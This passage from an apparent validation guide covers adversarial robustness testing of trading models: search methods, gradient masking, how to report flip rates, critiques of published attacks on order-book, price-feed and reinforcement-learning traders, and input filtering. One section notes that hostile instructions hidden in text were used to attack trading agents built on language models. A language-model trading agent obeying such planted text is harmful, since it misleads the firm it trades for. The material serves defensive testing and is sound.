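The effect also depends on how long the price change lasts. If a price is wrong for k records in a row, the effect is w(t) − w(t+k), and if the price never reverts, it is w(t). A brief change in the middle of the window therefore doesn't affect the equal-weight model's output, but a lasting rise does, as it should. The model is always exposed to an error in the latest price, because the return that might cancel the error hasn't happened yet.

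### Neural networks and sudden jumps

In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so no input has a fixed weight. Near any given point, the gradient can be used in place of fixed weights. It lists a slope for each input, which is how fast the score changes as that input changes, and standard training software can compute it quickly. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient for a one-step attack that moves every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its slope. With ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, the attack made a neural network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits.

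The gradient is reliable only close to the starting point. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined image networks made of many linear pieces joined together. The straight line from an ordinary image to its altered version crossed many of these pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. According to the paper, this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for networks. The arithmetic for linear models still holds, and the one-step attack still often works. But for a network, ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values is only a rough estimate of the worst shift, so a good search recalculates the gradient after every small step.

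Some jumps come mainly from the code around the network, such as a trading threshold. In the invented model that buys above 2 basis points, a forecast of 1.99 produces no order and a forecast of 2.01 produces a full-sized one. Rounding can cause similar jumps in the inputs. If the code rounds a size-weighted average price to the nearest cent, a move from $10.0049 to $10.0051 changes the input from $10.00 to $10.01, so a change of 0.2 basis points becomes a change of 10.

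Rescaling is harder to spot. Firms may divide each return by recent volatility so that the model's inputs have a similar scale on calm and turbulent days. In a very calm market the divisor is small, so a move of one basis point becomes an input of 2 when volatility is half a basis point, compared with 0.2 when volatility is five basis points.

One wrong price can also change the volatility estimate. Suppose 100 returns are typically about 5 basis points in size, and one recorded price is 50 basis points too high. This creates one false return of about +50 basis points and another of about −50. The measured volatility rises from 5 to nearly 9 basis points, and every other input shrinks by about 42%. When the false returns drop out of the window, all the inputs expand again, and the model's output may jump while the market is quiet.

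Recurrent networks, such as the LSTMs that Goldblum and colleagues tested, carry a memory from one record to the next, so a change can affect the output long after the price is back to normal. In a simple version, the network multiplies its memory by a fixed number at each step and adds the new input. After about 70 records, half of the disturbance is left if that number is 0.99, but the disturbance has doubled if it is 1.01. The validator should therefore keep running the model well beyond the end of the altered data.

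### Setting up the test and trying random changes

The test needs a sample of market moments that the model never trained on, from both calm and turbulent days. For each moment, the validator runs the full pipeline, from raw prices to the final order, and records the score, the margin and the order. The validator then specifies which prices or orders may change, by how much, and for how long.

The validator must also decide how much the attacker is assumed to know. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the model works. This exaggerates the danger from other traders, who normally can't see a firm's model. But the validator is also looking for instability that nobody intends to exploit, and full access helps with that.

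The first run uses random changes of the permitted size, and the checklist suggests at least 10,000 per input. If none of them flips the decision, the validator can be 95% confident that such noise would flip it less than about 3 times in 10,000. In the linear example with 100 inputs, however, 10,000 random tries have only about a 0.3% chance of finding a flip, even though a deliberately chosen change of the same size always flips the decision. Passing this run is therefore almost no evidence that the model resists manipulation.

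Testing random orders is still useful because it provides a baseline for the later results. Goldblum and colleagues placed random orders worth more than $2 million in the order book, but limited their chosen orders to $100,000. The chosen orders did more damage despite being smaller, so size could not be the reason.

### Searching for the worst change

A gradient search starts from the real data and improves a perturbation in small steps. Goldblum and colleagues calculated how adding shares at each price and moment would affect the model's error, added a few where they would increase it most, and repeated this up to 200 times. Their simple simulation kept each added order in the book until a trade occurred at its price. They rounded the orders to whole shares and stopped once the model gave a wrong answer or the orders required more than $100,000.

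This search stops when the model is wrong, and these models were already wrong on more than 60% of unaltered inputs. For those inputs, the search can't measure how small a change would flip the decision. To measure a flip rate, a validator should instead push the score away from the model's original decision, whether or not that decision was right.

Whole shares and whole ticks also make gradient searches less dependable. Goldblum and colleagues were almost unable to mislead models trained on Nvidia, which then cost about $180 a share and traded about a fifth of Ford's volume. They attribute this to orders moving the average price only in coarse steps, and suspect that models for such shares are more robust in general. They may be right, but rounding can also disrupt the small steps the search relies on, so the search can miss a combination of whole-share orders that would have worked.

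A gradient-free search can help separate these possibilities. The simplest version makes a random change, keeps it if the score moves closer to the threshold, undoes it otherwise, and repeats thousands of times. It can work in whole shares and ticks, and it suits decision trees, which have no useful gradient because their output changes only in jumps. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) developed a more sophisticated version for image networks, which found about as many failures as the leading gradient methods, and in some cases significantly more.

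If the allowed change has only a few parameters, the validator can try nearly every combination of their values. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) did this for a network that forecasts cryptocurrency prices. It inserted one hypothetical order at randomly chosen times, varied the order's size and distance from the best price over a grid, and averaged the effect on the forecast. Orders away from the best price could also move the forecast, so a test that adds orders only at the best bid and ask would miss this effect.

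Using several search methods makes a large difference to the result. AutoAttack, a standard package for image models, combines different gradient searches with a gradient-free one. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 models that other researchers had tried to protect, the measured robustness fell in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

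### Gradient masking

A model can appear robust only because its gradient gives the search no useful direction. This is called gradient masking, and a validator can produce it with one line of code. Suppose a model turns its score z into a probability using the common formula 1 / (1 + e^−z), and the firm buys when the probability is above one half. Multiplying every score by 50 changes neither the decisions nor the smallest change that flips each of them. But a score of 1 becomes 50, and an ordinary computer then stores the probability as exactly 1 and its slope as zero. A gradient search on the probability therefore has no direction to follow and finds no flip, although a search on the score itself would find one easily.

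Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identify three sources of gradient masking: operations with a missing or misleading slope, randomness in the model, and long chains of repeated computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Trading models probably have the first because they round values, and the third because they use recurrent memory. The paper examined nine published defences for image models and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

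Most of these problems have workarounds. Athalye and colleagues apply rounding when they compute the model's output but ignore it when they compute the gradient. To handle randomness, they average the gradient over many runs.

The same paper lists symptoms a validator can check for. A single large step should not beat many small ones, nor should a search without gradients beat one that uses them. Random tries should not find flips that the gradient search missed, and larger changes should produce more flips. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a truly robust model's results should not get much worse when the validator switches to a stronger search.

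Another symptom on the list is a search that fails to flip some decisions even with no limit on the size of the change. The search is probably at fault, but order-book features often have limits of their own that can also cause this. In the invented model that adds 1.5 times the imbalance to 1.6, the forecast stays between 0.1 and 3.1 unless something else in the market changes, so no set of orders can make it forecast a fall, with or without masking.

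The most practical way to check a direct search of the original model is to test whether price changes found on a second model transfer to it. The validator trains the second model on the same data, makes it as similar to the original as possible, finds the changes that affect it worst, and applies them to the original. The direct search uses more information about the original and should do better, so if the second model's changes cause more flips, the direct search has failed.

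Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. Under a direct gradient attack, a network trained by reinforcement learning still classified 55.77% of images correctly, compared with 5.00% for a conventionally trained network of the same design. When the attack instead used changes computed on the conventional network, the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy fell to 8.29%. Under a gradient-free attack, the two networks scored 11.96% and 11.6%. Reinforcement learning had made the harmful changes harder to find but had not removed them. These numbers may not carry over to trading, but a firm that trains its model this way has good reason to run the transfer check.

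Goldblum and colleagues suspected masking in their own LSTMs. The LSTMs resisted the direct search better than their other neural networks did, but orders computed elsewhere fooled them more often than any other model. Those orders were also several times larger relative to the order book, so masking is a plausible explanation but not the only one.

### What to report

The main result is a curve of the flip rate against the size of the change, because which of two models is more robust can depend on the size tested. Suppose model A flips on 2% of inputs at one basis point and 60% at five, while model B flips on 10% and 15%. Model A is better against small noise but much worse against a determined trader. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues generally for testing several sizes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) draws such curves with the same number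 of search steps at every size, so that a rise in the curve reflects larger changes and not a longer search.

Random price changes and those chosen to flip the model's decision should each have their own curve. The gap between the curves shows how much of the model's apparent stability depends on nobody trying to flip its decision.

The smallest flipping change is the size, for each input, at which the decision first changes. The median summarizes these sizes better than the average because some decisions may never flip within the allowed range. For a linear model, the formula gives the exact value. For a network, the search gives only an upper limit, because a better search might find a smaller change. A report can therefore say that the search found no flip below 3 basis points, but it needs a mathematical proof to say that none exists.

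The validator should also calculate how much each flip would change the firm's position in dollars, since neither number measures this. If the model goes from holding to buying 1,000 shares at $10, the change is $10,000. If it goes from buying 1,000 to selling 1,000, the change is $20,000. If the model repeats its order every few seconds, the total also depends on how long the altered output lasts. The report should give the largest change as well as the median, since a model that rarely flips may do so on its biggest orders. This measure also works for models that set the position size directly and so have no classes to flip.

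### Why a flip near the threshold may be correct

Researchers who study image models usually treat any flip under a small change as an error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* states the underlying assumption that small changes don't alter the input's true class, so a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Goodfellow and colleagues also expect the same answer after a small change, but only where the classes are well separated.

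Classes such as "buy" and "hold" are not separated at all. Suppose the threshold of 2 basis points covers the cost of trading. A forecast of 1.99 means "hold" and a forecast of 2.01 means "buy", and both decisions are right if the forecasts are. On a $10,000 order, a forecast of 2.01 leaves an expected profit of one cent after costs, so it hardly matters which way the decision goes. (The firm may still care if the model flips back and forth and pays the spread each time.)

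A half-tick rise in the midpoint is sometimes the start of a real move, so a good model may be right to raise its forecast. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that always outputs "hold" has a flip rate of zero.

A flip rate can be misleading without margins. For example, if the same perturbation flips 100 of the 1,000 decisions made by each of two hypothetical models, both have a flip rate of 10%.

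| Margin before the change | Decisions by each model | Flips in model A | Flips in model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 basis points | 150 | 95 | 15 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 basis points | 550 | 5 | 55 |
| Above 1.5 basis points | 300 | 0 | 30 |

Nearly all of model A's flips occurred when its forecast was close to the threshold. Model B flipped one decision in ten regardless of how far its forecast was from the threshold, so a small change sometimes moved its forecast by more than 1.5 basis points. The validator should investigate those 30 flips first and check how far each forecast moved, because a forecast that barely crosses the threshold is less worrying than one that goes from +4 to −4.

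The firm could also lower either flip rate without fixing the model. If it raised the buying threshold from 2 basis points to 10 and lowered the selling threshold to match, the model would rarely trade and so rarely flip, but small price changes would move its forecasts as much as before.

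## What published tests on trading models have found

Since about 2020, researchers have run such tests on trading models, mostly small models they built themselves. The two most detailed studies are still from 2021. In one, the attacker adds orders to an exchange's order book, and in the other, alters the price feed. Later work covers models that learn by trial and error, general-purpose forecasting models, and language models that trade.

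Many of the headline numbers are misleading on their own. A fall in accuracy means little unless the reader knows how accurate guessing would be and how much random changes of a similar size affected accuracy.

### Adding orders to Nasdaq order books

Goldblum and colleagues used order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. For each stock, they trained a linear model, a plain neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM on the first hour of 16 trading days, then tested them on the first hour of the next four. They call the models a testbed and don't claim that the models rival what trading firms use.

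The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts on unaltered data, under random orders (with a budget above $2 million), and under chosen orders (with a budget of up to $100,000). Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Share and model | Unaltered data | Random orders | Chosen orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford, linear | 34.66 | 34.39 | 16.66 |
| Ford, plain network | 36.56 | 33.12 | 7.22 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.40 | 35.54 | 21.76 |
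| General Electric, linear | 36.41 | 35.03 | 19.53 |
| General Electric, plain network | 36.87 | 33.65 | 9.87 |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.65 | 33.01 | 20.59 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.15 | 37.47 | 28.98 |
| Nvidia, plain network | 35.69 | 34.39 | 27.60 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.11 | 35.88 | 35.56 |

On Ford, the plain network lost 29.34 points. The successful attacks needed about $24,000 of orders on average and increased the number of shares in the order book by only 0.4%.

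The search overturned 80% of the plain network's correct forecasts on Ford, compared with 52% for the linear model and 40% for the LSTM. These shares are more informative than the network's 29-point fall in accuracy, which overstates the loss of skill because the network was only 3.2 points better than guessing to begin with. Its accuracy fell far below the 33.3% expected from guessing because the search used the right answer each time to push the model away from it. The same search could drive a model with no skill from 33.3% towards zero.

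Goldblum and colleagues say that random orders barely impaired the models, but on Ford these orders cut the plain network's accuracy from 36.56% to 33.12%, which erased its whole advantage over guessing. A model with such a small advantage can therefore lose it without a deliberate attack. The random orders were very large, though, so the contrast with the chosen orders still holds.

It is also uncertain how much better than guessing some of these models were. Goldblum and colleagues measured accuracy on 10,000 one-minute windows and give a standard error of about half a point. But all the windows came from four hours of trading, which contain only 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes. With that many independent forecasts, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the linear model's 34.66% on Ford is hardly distinguishable from guessing. Sampling error may also explain why random orders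 appeared to improve the linear model on Nvidia by 3.32 points, but the drop under chosen orders is much too large to explain this way.

The models for Nvidia stock barely changed their forecasts under the chosen orders, perhaps because of the coarse steps described earlier. The search overturned 23% of the plain network's correct forecasts and 4% of the LSTM's. Successful attacks on the LSTM needed only about $5,300 on average, but that average excludes the 96% of correct forecasts that the search failed to overturn, so it doesn't show that the LSTM is cheap to attack.

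### Orders planned in advance

No trader could carry out the attack in the table. The search chose orders for the start of each minute using data from the whole minute, the direction the price would move next, and the model's weights.

Goldblum and colleagues also computed universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is computed once, in advance, and changes a model's output on many inputs not yet seen. Theirs was a one-minute schedule of orders that specified how many shares to add at each moment and how far from the best price to place them. They computed it on the training days to produce one particular forecast, such as "down", and then replayed it on the test days. They counted a success only if the model's original forecast was correct and differed from the target.

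The results for Ford also show how well the schedules transfer to other models.

| Model under attack | Schedule computed on the linear model | Schedule computed on the plain network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 9.5% fooled | 11.9% fooled |
| Plain network | 23.75% fooled | 36.1% fooled |
| LSTM | 31.21% fooled | 40.46% fooled |

The schedule from the linear model fooled the LSTM more than three times as often as it fooled the linear model itself, so an attacker may not need a good copy of the target model. The added orders totaled about 1% of the shares in the order book.

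People can also understand these schedules. A schedule that produces a "down" forecast places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, so that the size-weighted average price appears to swing downward. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the search found something close to spoofing without being given a description of it.

This is the most realistic of their tests, but it has two gaps. They give no result for a random schedule of the same size, so any extra orders may have been enough to change some of the forecasts counted as successes. They also replayed recorded trading, in which nobody reacts to the new orders. In a real market, other firms' algorithms would read those orders too and might change the order book before the minute was over.

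### Altering a price feed by two basis points

Nehemya and colleagues used one-minute price records for large US companies from September 2017 to February 2018. Each of their three neural networks read 25 minutes of prices and volumes, reduced to 17 features, and forecast whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes.

The researchers computed a universal perturbation from 120 windows taken from three days in early January, meant to make the models always forecast a rise. They then added it to windows from the next six weeks. Averaged over the closing prices in a window, its size was about 0.02% of the price, or two basis points (between 2.2 and 2.8 in the detailed results), so some individual prices may have changed by more.

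On average, the models forecast a rise on more than 92% of the altered inputs, compared with about 50% of the unaltered ones. Half of the test windows came before rises and half before falls.

Random noise of the same size moved that rate by no more than two points on average. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that noise doesn't affect the models' predictions. In their own results, though, the same noise changed between 16% and 18% of forecasts. (They define this figure as the share of misclassified inputs. The models were already wrong about a third of the time on clean data, so it only makes sense as the share of forecasts that changed.)

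Both numbers can be true because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate. Suppose a model forecasts 100 rises and 100 falls. If noise turns 17 rises into falls and 17 falls into rises, the model still forecasts 100 rises, so the rate is the same, but 34 of the 200 forecasts (17%) have changed.

The chosen perturbation changed 40% to 44% of forecasts, which is nearly every forecast that wasn't already a rise. About one forecast in six also depended on price errors of two basis points that nobody had chosen, which a risk officer may find more worrying.

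A perturbation computed on one network also worked on the other two 93% to 95% of the time for Apple and IBM. Nehemya and colleagues suspect this is because all three networks shared the code that turns prices into features. If so, the result applies more to firms that use the same open-source code than to firms that build their own.

The perturbation became less effective as the weeks passed and was least effective from 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply. An attacker would have to recompute it regularly, and it would be least reliable during sharp market falls, when a wrong order could do the most damage.

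### Is 67% accuracy credible?

The three networks got the direction right 65.6% to 68.3% of the time on the test data. That is suspiciously good.

A share with a daily volatility of 1% moves up or down by an average of about 9 basis points over five minutes. If a model predicts the direction correctly 67% of the time, and does equally well on large and small moves, it gains an average of 9 basis points on 67 of every 100 trades and loses 9 on the other 33. Its average profit is about 3 basis points per trade. Trading in all 78 five-minute periods of a US trading day, it would earn about 2.4% a day before costs. Reinvesting those profits for a year would multiply the firm's money more than 300 times.

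One possible explanation is averaging. The models' return features compare the average price in one five-minute block with the average in the block before. Nehemya and colleagues describe the target as the price movement at the end of the next five minutes, but if their code also measured the target as a change between block averages, the task would be much easier. By the end of a block, the price has often already moved above or below the block's average, and the next average will probably be on the same side. With five prices in each block, predicting that it will be gives the right direction about 70% of the time, even for a price that moves at random. Nobody could profit from this prediction, because traders can't buy at the average price of a block that has already ended.

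A small change in recent prices may easily change the output of a network that has learned to compare the latest price with a recent average, while a model with a real edge may respond to something else. This is only a guess, but it is a reason to treat the experiment as good evidence that these three networks are fragile and weaker evidence about models that make money.

The 92% figure does not apply to every forecast in a continuous feed. Nehemya and colleagues tested separate windows, each with the perturbation aligned from the first minute to the last. When a live model forecasts every minute, each price appears in 25 successive windows, at a different position each time, so a perturbation aligned with one window is misaligned in the next 24. The attacker might still control one forecast every 25 minutes, which could be enough.

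### One-share orders in empty ticks

The third study from 2021, *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, tested how the format of the order book affects a model's stability rather than searching for a worst case. Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues at J.P. Morgan used a public dataset of five shares traded in Helsinki over ten days.

Most models receive the order book as a list of the best prices on each side that have orders waiting, with the number of shares at each. The list skips empty prices, so when someone places a one-share order at an empty price near the top of the book, every entry behind it moves down one place and the last one drops off. Wu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which four one-share orders change the 20 numbers in the list by a total of nearly 400. If each price has its own fixed place, with a zero where there are no orders,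 the same four orders change the numbers by a total of 4.

For the test, the researchers filled empty ticks with minimum-size orders. None of these orders changed the best bid or ask, so the right forecast stayed the same. The table shows accuracy with the usual list format, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Unaltered data | Sell side filled | Buy side filled | Both sides filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
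| Linear | 52.98% | 49.81% | 51.65% | 49.40% |
| Plain network | 60.14% | 55.75% | 55.05% | 50.26% |
| LSTM | 70.74% | 65.85% | 63.33% | 57.79% |
| DeepLOB | 77.30% | 69.02% | 63.94% | 51.35% |

DeepLOB is a network designed for order books. It was the most accurate model on clean data and lost the most, 26 points. Its convolutional layers apply the same calculation at every place in the list, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this stops working once the entries have moved. (Their text gives a final accuracy of 47.5%, not the 51.35% in their results table.)

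When each price had a fixed place in the input, adding extra orders changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.02 points. DeepLOB can't take input in that format, but another deep network scored 78.8% with and without the extra orders.

This result matters to an ordinary validator because it doesn't require an attacker. Honest traders place small orders at empty prices all the time, although they would rarely fill every gap at once. Wu and colleagues didn't test fewer of these orders, so it isn't clear how quickly accuracy falls as orders are added. They also tested the fixed format only against the change it was designed to withstand, so a gradient search might still find orders that cause errors.

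The 77% and Goldblum's 37% are not comparable because the two studies used different markets, forecasting periods and class sizes. The three classes were unequal here, so always guessing the most common one would score more than 33.3%.

### Traders that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning trader chooses actions directly, so a perturbation can change a whole sequence of trades. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) presents two attacks on deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each possible action and take the one with the highest estimate. The paper reports that the attacks worked on both benchmark and real-world agents.

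Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Piazza and colleagues on two such agents trading bitcoin for dollars. The agents were most sensitive to changes in the latest prices. An attacker could also train an imitation of an agent by watching its decisions, compute the price changes on the imitation, and use them successfully on the original. The agents often lost money without any clear change in their total reward, the number they had learned to maximise, so a supervisor monitoring only the reward could have missed the attack.

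The same survey covers two attacks on models that forecast from daily share prices. In one, which it credits to Fursov and colleagues, changing one price in a 30-day window of Google's share prices could reverse the forecast, even though the change was within the normal daily range. In the other, by Gallagher and colleagues, altered prices cost a simulated trading strategy about $200,000. The survey, by Zeng and colleagues, attributes Goldblum's study to Battista, so a validator should check these details against the original papers.

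In most of these experiments, the attacker edits the model's inputs. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023), Ataiefard and Hemmati had the attacker trade instead. They used ABIDES, a simulated exchange where prices respond to orders, and trained the attacker to place orders that would make the target agent lose money. They ran each market twice, with and without the attacker.

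The adversary cut a simple agent's profit by 139.4%, enough to turn a $100 profit into a loss of about $39. It cut a more sophisticated agent's profit by 93.7% and the profit of an agent developed by an industry partner by 85.5%. That last agent is the closest to a commercial product in any of these studies.

Because the simulated market reacts to orders, this test avoids the main weakness of replayed data. But the adversary had information that a real trader would lack. Ataiefard and Hemmati assume it can see each of the victim's decisions, which they say many trading platforms make public, though an order book like Nasdaq's doesn't identify traders. In training, the adversary's reward also depended on the probability the victim gave to its chosen action, which no exchange publishes. The test compares a market with the adversary to one without it, so it doesn't show how much of the damage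 came from well-chosen trades and how much from having another active trader in the market. A trader placing random orders of the same total value would be a better comparison.

### Order books and general forecasting models since 2025

Published attacks on newer order-book models seem to be scarce. The closest study is *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, which used the grid of hypothetical orders described in the last section. For bitcoin, adding a large buy order near the best price raised the network's forecast, and adding a large sell order lowered it. The effect was greatest for orders of at least $50,000 placed within several basis points of the best price. On the sell side, it was still detectable ten basis points away. For ether, the effect showed no consistent pattern with order size or distance from the best price.

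The experiment shows that this network would change its forecast, which is a narrower result than the paper's conclusion that the order book is spoofable. Whether the price would move depends on how many traders use similar models and how much they trade. The narrower result is the useful one for a validator who wants to know how a firm's own model would respond.

More work has gone into time-series foundation models. Developers train these on data from many fields so they can forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models, including TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai.

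Their method avoids one of the unrealistic assumptions in Goldblum's first attack, that the attacker knows what will really happen. The attacker instead takes the model's own forecast, turns it upside down or adds a steady drift, and searches for a small input change that produces the altered forecast. Some of the searches used the model's gradient, and others used only the forecasts it returned. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, which is a fair assumption if a firm builds on a model that anyone can download.

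Zhang and colleagues report that small input changes could reverse the trend in a forecast, shift the forecast in time or change its size. Like Piazza's bitcoin traders, the models were most sensitive to the latest values, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic for returns.

In these tests, the six models forecast data from fields such as energy, weather, transport, health care and sales, not market prices. Many of these series have daily or weekly rhythms, which share prices mostly lack. The results therefore show that the method works on this type of model, but not how large a price change it would need.

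Zhang and colleagues scale the permitted change by the variance of the input, so its size depends on the units. If a share's price has a standard deviation of ten cents, the variance is 0.01 when the price is measured in dollars but 100 when it is measured in cents. The same setting would then allow a change of one cent in the first case and one dollar in the second. A validator who borrows the method should scale by the standard deviation instead, which avoids this problem.

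### Language models that barely trade

Some newer trading systems use large language models, which read market data as text and decide what to buy or sell. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of these models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Its trading part replays historical cryptocurrency prices under four conditions. The first leaves prices unchanged. The second adds random noise of about 2% and occasional spikes in volume. The third adds false breakouts and altered trends, and the fourth adds false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average rises above a long-term one.

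The score out of 100 combines return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades, and the largest fall in value. Seven of the twelve models scored between about 32 and 34 under every condition. (The abstract says eight of thirteen, apparently because it includes a second version of one model.)

Yuan and colleagues think these models probably hardly traded, or bought once and held. An agent that ignores prices can't be misled by them, so these models could appear to be the most robust in the test only because they were inactive, like the model that always outputs "hold".

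The remaining five models scored higher and seem to have traded actively.

| Model | Unaltered prices | Random noise | False breakouts and trends | False trading signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |

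Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model from Google, had the best score on unaltered prices, but its score fell 28.5 points to 34.2 under random noise. Yuan and colleagues conclude that its sensitivity to price signals made it both the most successful model and the easiest to exploit. They may be right, but 34.2 is almost the same as the scores of the models that hardly traded, so the noise may have stopped it from trading rather than caused it to make bad trades. Comparing the number of trades in each condition would settle this.

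Oddly, random noise hurt Gemma3-27B much more than the false signals did, and GPT-4o did better with false signals than without them. The noise was large, about a hundred times the size of Nehemya's perturbation. The false signals targeted common trading rules, not these models, so they are not a worst case for any model. The differences may partly be luck, because each model ran only once, on six cryptocurrency tasks.

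The benchmark would be easier to interpret if it included an agent that never trades and another that buys on the first day and holds. A firm running a similar test can add both with almost no extra work, and should report the number and value of trades next to every robustness score.

*TraderBench* changes prices, but language models can also read news and messages, so an attacker could target them through text, for example by altering headlines. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* mainly uses hostile instructions hidden in text to test teams of language models that trade six technology shares. A test that only changes prices would miss these attacks.

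### The studies compared

| Study | What it tested | Allowed change | Comparison | Main result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldblum and colleagues, orders chosen for each input | Three types of model on Nasdaq order books | Up to $100,000 of added orders | Random orders with a budget above $2 million | Overturned 80% of a plain network's correct forecasts on Ford | Attacker knows the future and the model |
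| Goldblum and colleagues, orders planned in advance | The same models, on Ford | Orders adding about 1% to the book | No random schedule | Fooled up to 40% of another model's eligible correct forecasts | Nobody reacts to the orders |
| Nehemya and colleagues | Three networks on one-minute US share prices | About 0.02% of the price, in the data feed | Random noise of the same size | Target forecast on over 92% of inputs, from about 50% | Implausibly high accuracy on clean data |
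| Wu and colleagues | Several models on five Helsinki shares | Minimum-size orders in empty ticks | Unaltered book | DeepLOB fell from 77.30% to 51.35% | Tested only one kind of change |
| Ataiefard and Hemmati | Three reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated market | Trades within a fixed budget | Same market without the adversary | Profits fell by 85.5% to 139.4% | Adversary sees the victim's decisions |
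| Zhang and colleagues | Six general forecasting models | Small changes to recent values | The model's original forecast | Small changes steered the forecasts | No market prices |
| Yuan and colleagues | Twelve language models trading cryptocurrency | Noise and false signals in prices | Unaltered prices | Seven models barely changed; one fell by 28.5 points | One run on six tasks |

None of these studies shows that an attacker could make a profit after costs in a live market. Goldblum and colleagues estimate that their attacks cost less than a dollar each on average, before fees, because few of the orders are filled and prices rise about as often as they fall. But to make a profit, the attacker would also have to gain something from the misled firm's trades.

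Suppose an attacker buys $1 million of a $9 share and then tricks a firm into buying $100,000 more. If $1 billion of the share trades each day, the square-root estimate gives a price rise of about two basis points, which earns the attacker about $200. Buying at the ask and selling at the bid costs one cent a share, or about $1,100. To profit, the attacker would need to mislead many firms at once, choose a share with much less trading, or deal directly with the misled firm at a better price, as Walter did with Dutch bonds.

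The experiments also did not run the altered forecasts through a real firm's pre-trade controls and position limits, which might have blocked some of the resulting orders. For their random changes, Goldblum, Nehemya, Yuan and their colleagues used artificial noise rather than recorded market noise, which could flip more decisions at the same size.

Someone may have misled a learned trading model for profit even though no case has been published. A firm that lost money this way might take the loss for an ordinary bad trade, and if it found the cause, it would have little reason to publish it.

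## Making a model less sensitive, and what that costs

The cheapest remedies for an oversensitive model are to correct its input data or limit how far one forecast can move the firm's position. Both leave the model unchanged. Retraining it costs more and can weaken its forecasts.

### Comparing feeds and filtering prices

Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a trader collect the same market data from several brokers, compare the copies and discard whatever doesn't match. If two feeds disagree, the trader knows something is wrong but not which feed to trust. With three feeds, the trader can use the middle price, so a fault or break-in at one supplier has little effect. The feeds must be independent, because three vendors that resell the same combined feed will all pass on its errors.

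The main difficulty is timing, because two accurate feeds that arrive a second apart will often differ by a basis point or so. If the firm ignores gaps below 4 basis points to avoid constant alarms, it will miss a perturbation of 2 basis points. Matching records by the exchange's timestamps solves most of the timing problem, but the firm then has to wait for the slowest feed. Nehemya and colleagues expect some traders to prefer the risk of an attack to the extra expense and lost speed. A regulator can compare the feeds afterwards, when speed doesn't matter.

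An outlier filter needs only one feed. The simplest kind discards any price too far from the previous one, which catches a misplaced decimal point but not small errors. A running median, which replaces each price with the middle one of the latest three, also catches smaller errors. Suppose a share trades at $100.00, a faulty record shows $100.50, and the next two records show $100.01. The median goes from $100.00 to $100.01, and the false price never reaches the model. But if the price really jumps to $100.50 and stays there, the model receives the new price one record late. With one-minute records, that delay takes up a fifth of a five-minute forecast period.

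A learned filter might recognise altered data that a simple rule would miss. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on data in which 10% of the examples contained their perturbation. The simpler detector, which compared each example with its nearest neighbours, failed to find the altered data. A neural network found more of it but raised many false alarms. Both detectors got worse as the weeks passed, even though training them on the perturbation they had to find gave them an unrealistic advantage.

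False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because altered data are presumably much rarer than one example in ten. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered examples and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If one example in ten is altered, two thirds of its alarms are correct. If one in 10,000 is altered, only about one alarm in 550 is correct.

### Entry and exit thresholds, and smoother position sizes

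A forecast that hovers around a threshold can make a firm trade far too often. Suppose the invented model, which buys above 2 basis points, trades a $100 share with a one-cent spread. If the forecast alternates between 1.9 and 2.1, the firm keeps buying and selling, and pays one basis point for each round trip. Separate thresholds for buying and selling prevent this. If the firm buys above 2 but sells only below 1, it buys once and holds.

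The wider the gap between the thresholds, the longer the firm keeps a position after the reason for it has faded. The gap can also prolong the effect of a misleading order. In the first section's example, such an order raises the forecast from 1.6 to 2.1 and the firm buys. When the trader cancels the order, the forecast falls back to 1.6. With a single threshold the firm would then sell, but with an exit threshold of 1 it keeps the shares.

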